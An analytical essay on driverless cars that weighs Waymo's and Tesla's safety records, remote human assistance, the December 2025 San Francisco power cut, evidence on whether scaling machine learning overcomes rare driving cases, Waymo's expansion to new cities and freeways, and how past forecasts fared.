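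For the first few years they are clearly right. Waymo still had a safety driver in nearly every car in 2018, so it would have gained nothing from owning 82,000 cars. The deals were also for "up to" that number, which committed Waymo to very little, so they are better evidence of what it hoped to do in 2018 than of what it could do.

The later years are harder to interpret. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver since 2020, so in the early 2020s it could have put many more cars on the streets it already served. Cost is a good reason why it didn't. At $125,000 each, 82,000 cars would have cost more than $10 billion, for a service that lost money and had permission to run in only a handful of places. Waiting for a cheaper car made sense even if the driving was good enough. The fleet has doubled since August 2025, mostly with expensive Jaguars, which suggests that Waymo has become more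 confident in the driving or in its investors' support. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported that only about 300 of the cheaper Ojais were in service when Waymo opened them to all riders in three cities.

The two explanations also overlap. Waymo's cars were expensive partly because they carried 29 cameras and five lidars, which the company bought to make the driving reliable. When its engineers got the cars to drive as well with fewer sensors, that technical advance lowered the cost.

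Tesla is harder for this view to explain. It builds millions of cars and uses cheap sensors, yet its robotaxi fleet is a third the size of Waymo's. In October 2026 it told investors that it hoped to deliver the first Cybercabs to private buyers by the end of the year, but to give customers software that drives unsupervised only in mid-2027. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that until then buyers would have a car that neither its software nor a person could drive.

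## How safely driverless cars drive, and how much human help they need

Cost and permits can be the main barriers to driverless cars only if the cars already drive well enough. Most of the evidence on how well they drive is about Waymo, because it publishes both its crashes and its mileage, while other companies publish little or no mileage. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo made this comparison itself, so it matters how it chose the human drivers.

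### Matching Waymo's cars with human drivers

Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report any physical contact to NHTSA, while human drivers usually don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. A raw count of these reports would make Waymo's cars look very unsafe. The company's main comparison with human drivers therefore covers only crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag, though it also publishes downloadable figures for minor collisions.

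Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts for ordinary streets in the counties it serves. It raises the number of injury crashes by nearly half to account for unreported ones, because NHTSA estimates that about a third are never reported to the police. Waymo then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there, so that it compares them with people driving in the same places. This weighting also changes the human benchmark slightly with each release. Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day because public mileage figures are yearly averages. This probably makes its cars look worse by comparison if they drive more at night than most people do.

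The table covers the 220.6 million miles driven through March 2026. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the 95% intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 3 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
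| Airbag opens in the Waymo | 0.06 | 1.11 | 13 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. In the latest, published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million Waymo miles with human driving and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The March figures follow the same pattern, with 13 such injury crashes where human drivers would have had 340. Rear-end collisions fell much less, from 139 to 73, as you would expect if most of them are caused by another driver hitting a Waymo from behind.

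### What outsiders found

The best independent check is the insurers' study from July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which found 68% fewer crashes (interval 60% to 75%). It used a different method from Waymo's. The researchers read companies' written accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes while driving themselves over 50 million miles. The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

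The agreement is weaker for individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, though the Austin result rests on two crashes. For San Francisco, they estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates about seven. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The lower benchmark is probably too low for those streets. Even against that benchmark, Waymo's cars had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes, so the choice of benchmark affects how large their advantage is but not whether they have one.

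Crash data show no sign that robotaxis provoke rear-end crashes by driving oddly, although critics sometimes suspect them of braking so abruptly that the car behind hits them. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's car was in front in 13 and behind in two. Its rate of being hit from behind was still 40% lower than human drivers', though the interval just includes no difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all American operators. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind, and it was no more likely than a human-driven car to be standing still when the other vehicle hit it.

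Jang also gives a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on companies' descriptions of their own crashes. An AI model read the descriptions and was told to judge who hit whom from the points of contact alone. In 26 crashes, separately recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed on only seven. Of 512 crashes in which a form named a police agency, the model graded 237 as not worth reporting because the written account never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues read carefully and didn't rely on a model, but they read the same kind of text, so they may have missed some of Waymo's reportable crashes. On the other hand, they made no allowance for the many crashes that human drivers never report, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

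Empty cars are a bigger problem. A robotaxi driving to its next passenger has no occupants to injure, and the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang found that 44% of the more severe crashes involved an injury when the automated car was occupied and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between automated and human-driven cars.

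If Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often per crash as its occupied ones, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 72%. Removing the allowance for unreported human crashes as well would leave about 59%. That figure is too harsh on Waymo, because people do leave crashes unreported and having nobody in the car to hurt is a real benefit. But that benefit depends on the empty miles not being extra traffic. In California nearly half of Waymo's miles are empty, so it drives almost two miles for each mile with a passenger. Measured per mile with a passenger, the 82% reduction becomes about 65%.

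Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the police or on anyone's interpretation of a narrative. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against the newest human-driven cars, so the gap isn't mainly due to comparing Waymo's new cars with old ones that lack automatic braking.

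These comparisons use human averages that include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating that average doesn't make a car "safe". The average is the right standard for deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on today's roads. A sober, attentive driver deciding whether to ride in one would want a stricter comparison, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers travel.

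### How many miles it takes

Injuries are common enough for Waymo's mileage to settle the matter on the streets it serves. Deaths are much rarer. Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than r. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r.

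Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars in 2016. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do that. They concluded that companies couldn't prove safety by test driving alone. That made sense for test fleets, but Waymo now drives 275 million miles in about 16 months.

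The required distance depends on the human death rate, which has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the distance falls to 214 million miles. It also depends on whether one counts deaths or vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the cities where Waymo operated, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars adds two vehicles to the count. At 2.2, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

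Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars over 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance, so the lack of deaths proved very little. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count the crash.

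Each fatal crash raises the distance needed. The 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one crash and 6.3 with two. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in only one, their rate is below the human rate of 2.2 with 95% confidence. If they were in two, the upper limit is 2.3 and the test narrowly fails. Waymo's table doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries, but the two categories together had only three crashes by the end of March. Waymo's cars probably have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but whether the data show this with 95% confidence depends on a single crash, and on whether the human benchmark suits streets that are slower than most. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones.

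Today's fleets have driven far too few miles to measure the death rate rather than just put an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. More miles also won't remove the difficulty that Waymo keeps changing its software and has begun to use a different car, so the miles that earlier versions drove are only indirect evidence about the current one.

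Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", which Compton reported in July, are much weaker evidence. Human drivers on the streets of Austin, where the service began, have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles by the insurers' count. At that rate, they would average 1.3 crashes over 380,000 miles. By luck alone, they would have none about 27% of the time, which would match Tesla's record even if "notable" incidents include every police-reported crash.

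Waymo's claim is based on over 700 times as many miles. Tesla's later announcement of 10 million "autonomous" miles could change that comparison if most of them were driverless, but Tesla needs to publish how many were, where the cars drove and what happened. Jang had to compare the types of crashes companies have, rather than how often they crash, because so few operators publish their mileage.

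### What remote staff can and cannot do

Crash records measure the whole system, including the people who help the car from an office. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask what those people do. Nearly all the companies replied that the staff only give advice and that the software keeps control of the vehicle. Aurora replied that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks remotely, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered should pull over safely by itself (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

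Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave the fullest description of how this help works. A Waymo sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. The simplest requests are to check whether the cabin is clean or someone is still inside, and harder ones are for a path around an obstacle. An agent answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. The car keeps making its own decisions and can reject the advice. In one Waymo demonstration, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Agents don't watch any car continuously, so they can't notice problems the car has missed.

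Remote helpers would respond too late to prevent a crash. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels almost seven metres while a signal goes to a foreign centre and back, not counting the time the helper takes to look at the picture and respond.

Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can make it move forward at two miles an hour to reach the shoulder. McNamara wrote in February that nobody had yet used the tool outside training. Tesla goes further, and its staff may drive a car themselves at up to ten miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the replies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

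All seven companies refused to reveal how often their cars ask for help, Markey announced on 31 March, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). McNamara called Waymo's figure a trade secret, and said only that requests per mile had fallen materially and that the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. California's data imply that staff deal with a stopped Waymo about once every 200 miles. If McNamara is right that most requests are resolved before an agent answers, the cars must ask for help much more often than that.

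Waymo disclosed that in February about 70 agents, half of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time to answer its cars' requests for help. They served 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week, which comes to about one hour of an agent's time for every 340 miles. A taxi driver averaging 20 miles an hour would need 17 hours to drive that far.

### Whether the person has gone or only moved

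Karpathy told Patel in their 2025 interview that companies like Waymo had moved the person out of sight rather than really removing them from the car. Brooks makes a similar complaint, and his yearly scorecard has a separate category for achievements that look like what a company promised but depend on people it doesn't disclose. He thinks the intervention rate, which the companies keep to themselves, will decide whether driverless cars make money. He also notes that Waymo uses an app called Honk to pay people outside its control centres around $20 for tasks such as going to close a door that a passenger left open.

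Waymo replies that giving a car advice isn't driving it. It has the stronger case on the amount of work, since one hour of human work in place of 17 is a large reduction. The people who close car doors don't weaken its case much either, because shutting a door takes no driving skill. But Karpathy's point still holds if the remaining hour contains the hard part of the job.

A case examined by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, suggests that remote agents' advice can matter a great deal, even in basic situations. A Waymo came upon a school bus with its stop sign out and asked for help. A remote agent gave it wrong information, and the car acted on it and illegally passed the bus. Markey's office treats this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. But this is one case among a very large number of requests,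 so it doesn't show how often the software catches a mistake.

Markey's office also argues that a car that pulls over when it loses contact must depend on that contact. This is less convincing, because the car may still be able to drive without it, just as a pilot who lands because the radio has failed can still fly. It would be more useful to know how well the service keeps running when cars ask for help and nobody answers quickly, which happened in San Francisco shortly before Christmas.

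### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut began in one part of San Francisco in the late morning and spread across much of the city by nightfall, and the traffic lights went out. Drivers are supposed to treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, and most do, even if they have never read the rule. But Waymos stopped at dark junctions and stayed there. Where many of their routes crossed, enough gathered to block the junction completely.

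Three days later Waymo said, in a statement that Brooks quotes, that its software was designed to follow the rule. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent staff a request for "a confirmation check", a precaution left over from the early days of the service. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers. As the city urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to the depots in waves.

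A small pool of agents can support thousands of cars only because the cars normally need help at different times. Based on California's figures, a fleet driving four million miles a week needs staff to deal with about two stops a minute. In a power cut, hundreds of cars have the same problem in the same hour. Yet the total number of requests looks manageable. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, spread over ten hours, that would have been about 12 requests a minute, enough to keep six people busy at half a minute each. The requests must have come in bunches, taken much longer than usual, or reached too few agents with the right training, since Waymo lets people answer only the kinds of request they have passed a test for. Jams also make the problem worse, because a car waiting for an answer blocks others, which then need help too. Brooks notes that Waymo hasn't disclosed whether anyone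 saw the requests rising early in the day and called in more staff.

The cars failed by stopping, which is the kind of failure engineers would choose if they had to. A group of stopped cars can hold up an ambulance, but it doesn't appear in a table of injuries per million miles. So Waymo's excellent crash record is compatible with its worst day in San Francisco, and a city judging whether robotaxis can drive would have to consider both.

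Waymo responded by updating the whole fleet so that each car gets information about power cuts and can cross dark signals more decisively. Brooks thinks the confirmation check was in effect a debugging feature, which Waymo should have outgrown before deploying at scale and was now removing because it lacked the staff to support it. Waymo says the check came from an abundance of caution. The crash record at dark signals should eventually show who is right. If crashes there rise when the cars cross without asking a person, that person had been doing some of the driving.

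## Whether more data and larger models overcome the rare cases

Waymo has now replaced human confirmation with software at dark traffic signals. Whether companies can do the same for every other rare situation depends on how well machine learning handles things it has hardly ever seen. If more data and larger models are enough, driverless cars should improve roughly as fast as the rest of AI. Otherwise, engineers will have to find these situations and fix how the cars handle them, more or less one by one, and the cars will improve slowly even if AI advances quickly in areas such as mathematics.

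### Why rare events are hard to learn

Engineers often call this difficulty the "long tail". Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, complain that people use the phrase without defining it, and they prefer "curse of rarity", the title of their 2022 preprint. They use the term to mean that dangerous events are so rare, and arise from so many combinations of weather, road layout and human behaviour, that most driving data contain almost no information about them.

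A network learns through many small corrections. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the network's parameters, and applies the average. Suppose that only the dangerous examples carry useful information. The ordinary ones cancel out in the long run, but they never cancel exactly within one batch, so they add noise. If a share p of the examples is dangerous, Liu and Feng define the rarity r as −log₁₀(p), which makes r equal to 6 for one example in a million. They then prove, under certain assumptions, that

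variance of the correction from all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance from the dangerous examples alone.

When rare cases make up one in a million examples, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times larger. Variance falls in proportion to batch size, so a company relying on data alone to remove this noise would need at least a million times as many examples.

This is close to a worst case. The proof assumes that a network learns nothing on average from ordinary examples. That fits Liu and Feng's illustration, which is training simulated cars to attack the car under test. It fits driving in general less well, because a network learns from ordinary traffic how people move and how cars brake, which also helps in an emergency. The proof also assumes that an ordinary example changes the parameters as much as a dangerous one. Liu and Feng say this is most likely at the start of training.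 A network that already handles ordinary traffic well gets only small corrections from it, so the unusual examples should stand out more. The curse is real, but a factor of a million probably overstates it.

The imbalance is especially severe in perception. Liu and Feng put the ratio between common and rare kinds of object at more than a million to one, while the standard methods for rebalancing data work up to about a thousand to one. A car that misreads one camera frame will usually recover in the next, so the dangerous case is a run of misread frames, which is even rarer.

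### Making rare events less rare

The obvious remedy is to train on more unusual examples and fewer routine ones. In a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues with 30,000 hours of driving, adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). Tesla's idea for finding rare scenarios is "shadow mode", in which the software runs silently while a person drives and flags the moments when it would have acted differently. Liu and Feng note that the literature gives no details of how this works. Their own method, which trains only on safety-critical moments, greatly reduced the noise in tests.

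Companies can also simulate rare events. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator can start from a real drive and continue it with generated camera and lidar images, so engineers can show the driving software a tornado or an elephant in the road.

The elephant is only as realistic as the videos Genie learned from. That may be good enough, because a car mainly needs to notice a large animal and keep away from it. Simulating people is harder. If simulated people give way more readily than real ones, the car will seem safer than it is, and Liu and Feng warn that such errors can mislead engineers. Engineers also need a way to choose which unusual events to simulate.

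Liu and Feng's other hope is a model that reasons well enough to need few examples, as a learner driver does. They point out that models trained on language and images have begun to show this kind of reasoning, though they still make things up. This remedy would tie driving most closely to general AI. A company can also avoid some dangerous situations by programming the car to drive defensively or placing sensors along the road. Roadside sensors can backfire, however, because gathering the extra information takes time and complicates the decision.

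### What Waymo found when it scaled up

Waymo has published unusually detailed evidence on whether more data and larger models improve AI driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict what eight road users would do over the next 11 seconds, given the previous five. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, equal to 51 years of continuous driving.

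Language models improve along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as companies spend more computing power on training them. Waymo's models did too. Their error L followed

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞,

where C is the training compute, a and b are constants fitted to the results (b is negative), and L∞ is the error that remains however large C becomes.

Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how best to use more training compute. The ideal model size grew as C to the power 0.63 and the ideal amount of data as C to the power 0.44, where C is the compute. These exponents describe how to divide the compute, not how fast the error falls. With ten times the compute, the ideal model is about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as much data. By the same formula, making the best use of ten times the data would take nearly 200 times the compute.

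For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and it needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is because most driving is uneventful. A model learns little from a car going straight, so it has to train on a great many examples to cover the less common manoeuvres. If they are right, the curse of rarity affects the scaling law, and better-chosen data might substitute for a much larger fleet.

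The constant L∞ is less encouraging, because a curve with this floor on prediction error fitted the results much better than one without it. One possible reason is that people are unpredictable, and no model can reliably predict whether the driver ahead will turn left or right before she has decided. Baniodeh and colleagues lean towards more fixable causes, such as the limited amount of data, the overlap between examples cut from the same drive, and the use of simplified scene descriptions instead of camera images. Even a permanent floor wouldn't necessarily limit safety, because a car can slow down when it can't predict what someone will do.

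Waymo's follow-up on perception had more mixed results. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 483 million parameters on 50 million ten-second clips from more than ten American cities. Larger models and more data always helped, but each increase helped less than the one before, and the gains didn't follow the steady scaling law seen in language models. On a benchmark for detecting objects and the direction they face, increasing the model from 25 million to 96 million parameters raised the score from 47.8 to 71.5 out of 100. A further fivefold increase added only 6.8 points. Li and colleagues attributed the weaker returns from data to labels mostly generated by another model and to repetition, since even separate drives look much alike.

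Scale helped most with cyclists, the least common of the three kinds of object in the test. The finished model beat the previous best by 6.3 points on cyclists, compared with 1.8 on vehicles and 1.1 on pedestrians. This is a hopeful sign, though cyclists are much more common than hazards such as a mattress on the highway.

Other groups have mostly found the same steady gains. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) lists several studies in which driving models improved predictably with data, and argues that extra data help more when a model also learns to predict how the scene will develop, because a recorded steering path alone gives it little to learn from. Baniodeh and colleagues mention an exception, a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which the largest models overfitted, meaning they fitted their training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

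### What prediction error says about crashes

These scores don't measure crash rates. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about one serious crash in the 5.6 million miles covered by the 2025 study, and Waymo's trained safety drivers may well have had none. The average error over such data almost entirely reflects ordinary driving, so it could fall a lot even if the model learned nothing about handling the most dangerous mile in five million.

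Baniodeh and colleagues also tested the models' driving in simulation. They gave each model a little extra training to follow a route, then ran it through 30-second scenes chosen for variety and interest. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve much like the one for prediction error. This matters because several earlier studies had found that better predictions didn't lead to better driving. But the failure count can't be turned into injuries per million miles, because a car that dawdles at a junction counts the same as one that hits somebody. Baniodeh and colleagues add that they tested too narrow a range of compute to be sure the failures follow a scaling law.

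If dangerous failures did follow such a curve, it would explain Karpathy's march of nines. Suppose, for illustration, that failures fall with the square root of compute. Each nine would then require the same hundredfold increase in compute, and the bill would grow with it. Companies could keep going for as long as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. If failures also had a floor like L∞, at some point no amount of compute would achieve the next nine, and the company would need a different method or a smaller operating domain.

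### Waymo and Tesla as an experiment

Waymo and Tesla have taken opposite approaches to these questions. Waymo equips its cars with lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, and keeps them to areas it has prepared. Tesla relies on cameras and learns from customers, who have driven billions of miles almost everywhere with its supervised system. Tesla's larger amount of data did not let it remove its safety drivers first. Waymo was carrying the public without them in 2020, and Tesla began to do so on a small scale only in 2026.

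Some critics, including former enthusiasts for Tesla's approach, think Tesla has already shown that more data and larger models won't overcome the rare cases. They say Tesla had the cars, the data and the money, and still couldn't get deep learning to handle the rare cases. Waymo may never have 1% of Tesla's fleet, so they think it has even less reason to expect scale to work. The disengagement records give them some support, since Waymo and Tesla both gained about 0.3 nines a year over the long run, although Tesla had vastly more driving to learn from.

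But this is a badly controlled experiment, because the companies differ in their sensors, maps, operating domains and use of remote assistance. Tesla also learns from less than the billions of miles its cars drive, because they can't upload everything their cameras record. The company has to choose clips, and the curse of rarity implies that the choice matters more than the mileage.

Tesla's defenders blame its slow progress on its sensors. For years its cars had cameras of 1.2 megapixels, about a tenth of what a phone has. The defenders say this made driving harder for Tesla's software than for a human, like driving with poor eyesight, while Waymo made it easier for its software by using lasers to measure distances. If they are right, we can learn little about neural networks from Tesla's slow progress.

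Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With lidar alone, one of their models scored 74.9 on the detection benchmark. Cameras raised that to 75.7 and a map built from earlier drives raised it to 76.1, so the model did nearly as well with lidar alone. They didn't report a score for cameras alone, though, and the benchmark rewards exact positions in three dimensions, which is what lidar measures best. A camera system that places a parked van half a metre too far away would lose points but might still drive past it safely.

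The defenders' other explanation is the car's computer. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the network it can run, and they expect the next version to have about nine times as much. Until then, they say, scaling will not have had a clean test. Waymo's research models make this less convincing. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model that Li and colleagues trained would take up about one gigabyte. But a network that has to work out distances from pictures may need to be much larger. It also has to run many times a second, so speed could limit its size more than memory does.

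The critics reply that Tesla could put a far more powerful computer into a few test cars, at $100,000 each if necessary, and show investors the result. Tesla hasn't done so publicly, which is mild evidence that a larger model wouldn't be enough. The evidence isn't strong, because a company has little reason to train a network for a computer it can't sell.

A company can also get some of the benefit of a large model without installing it in the car. In distillation, a small model learns from answers produced by a large model in a data centre. Li and colleagues' smallest model scored 4.7% better after training this way than after training on human labels alone. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a small model could match a larger one, up to a point, by sampling many possible futures. This would let a car use more computing at a confusing junction than on an empty road.

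Other people blamed the old design of driving software, in which engineers joined separate networks with hand-written rules, and expected performance to jump once a company trained one network to do everything. Tesla made that change in version 12, but the owners' logs show no real gain until versions 13 and 14. Those gains could have come from larger networks, better data, or the new design once Tesla's engineers had learned to use it.

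The critics' boldest claim, that Tesla's approach doesn't work, became harder to defend in 2026. Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin show that cameras and a large fleet can reach Level 4 in some places, though it isn't yet clear how safely. Waymo has moved towards Tesla's approach by fitting its newest cars with fewer sensors. But Tesla, like Waymo, removed the driver only after restricting its service to a few cities, as one would expect if scale reduces the number of rare cases without eliminating them.

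### How quickly Waymo enters a new city

Some critics suspect that Waymo's engineers give special attention to every street the cars serve, which would be impractical for a whole country. If that were the main reason the cars work, each new city should take about as long to prepare as the last.

Waymo first drove without anyone at the wheel near Phoenix in 2017 and opened that service to the public in 2020. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (November 2025) announced driverless driving in Miami and, within weeks, in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and called this step, once a technical feat, "routine". The last four cities opened to public riders on the same day in February 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026). On 8 July, Waymo (2026) said it would soon start driving without specialists at the wheel in Denver,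 Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Three of those four cities had public riders by 1 September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

| Cities | Driverless driving began | First public riders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | 2017 | 2020 | About three years |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | Around the end of 2025 | 24 February 2026 | Two to three months |
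| Denver, San Diego, Tampa | After 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Under eight weeks |

The next stage has become quicker too. In San Antonio, Waymo took 33 weeks to go from its first public riders to letting anyone use the app, compared with six weeks in San Diego and Tampa.

These gaps leave out the months of mapping and supervised tests that come first, and they depend on more than the software. San Diego's date depended partly on a state permit, and Waymo may have picked cities that suit its cars. It also starts with small service areas, and the one in Las Vegas was still only 24 square miles in October. Even so, the fall from three years to under two months is good evidence that skill in ordinary city driving carries over from one city to another, at least between mapped American cities with warm climates.

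Waymo's plans abroad are slower. It has started preparing for Madrid and Toronto and aims to carry its first Toronto riders in 2028, two years away. The wait may be due to foreign law as much as to foreign roads.

Wayve, a London company, has tested generalisation more directly. It trains one network to drive without detailed maps, and in 2025 it demonstrated its cars, with a safety driver on board, in dozens of cities in Europe, North America and Japan, including places where traffic keeps to the opposite side of the road from Britain. The tour is evidence that ordinary driving can transfer between countries with little preparation, but not that the cars could handle rare cases.

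### Freeways and snow

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and by spring its cars were driving into closed ramps and lanes, a mistake few people would make. According to the recall report quoted by Neowin, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more such events followed on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving the next day and recalled about 4,000 cars.

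Roadworks are common enough that a commuter may pass some every week. The incidents were also clustered. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but Waymos all run the same software and tend to make the same mistake in the same place. A fault that is rare per mile can therefore involve seven cars in one day.

Every repair also reaches the whole fleet. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that Waymo began returning to freeways in Phoenix on 29 July, ten weeks after it left them. Waymo said that Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said that updated software would let the cars use freeways across its whole service area, including stretches with construction. Riders had to join a list for access, and the cars may still choose other roads. Waymo hasn't said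 whether its engineers wrote new rules for closed lanes or trained the network on more examples of them. Either way, people noticed a failure, withdrew the cars and worked on it for weeks, which looks more like fixing rare cases one at a time than like a model overcoming them as it grows.

Freeway driving skill doesn't yet transfer automatically between cities, or Waymo doesn't trust it to. Before offering freeway rides in Dallas, Waymo planned a round of driverless tests on the freeways there. A person who had learned to drive on freeways in Phoenix wouldn't need to practice again in Dallas.

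Snow is a different kind of problem because it is rare in Waymo's data but not in the world. Falling flakes scatter laser light, and settled snow hides lane markings and lengthens stopping distances. The 270 million miles in Waymo's September safety analysis come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, so they include very little snow, and driving as many miles again in those cities would add little more. Waymo can collect the missing examples by driving in cold places, but it has no similar way to collect examples of elephants on the road. Denver is central to that plan, according to Quartz (2026), and the cars meant for the city include the Ojai, whose driving system Waymo designed with snowier roads in mind. The service opened to the public there in September, so this is its first winter there with paying riders.

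## How earlier forecasts of driverless cars fared

People have been predicting when driverless cars will arrive for more than a decade, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check how well forecasters judged the difficulty. Industry executives did badly. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions they had made by 2017, of which 18 had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He did not then count a car as driverless if remote staff could help it, so his count may be slightly too low.

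The table gives a smaller and more varied set. Where a forecast still hasn't come true, the error is the delay so far.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Tesla began carrying the public without a safety driver in 2026, in parts of a few cities | 9 years late, and not yet complete |
| Chris Urmson, 2016 | Driverless cars in three to thirty years | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020 | 1 year late at the near end |
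| Ford, 2016 | A car with no steering wheel, carrying passengers in large numbers by 2021 | Ford gave up on Argo AI, the self-driving company it part-owned, in 2022 | Abandoned |
| Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxis in ten big US cities before 2025 | Waymo reached ten in February 2026 | None |
| Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxi that stops wherever riders like before 2032 | Waymo had something close in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Up to 8 years too cautious |
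| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all models in October 2026 | At least 4 years late |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million cars in 2020 that need no attention | None in 2020; over 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026 | At least 6 years late |
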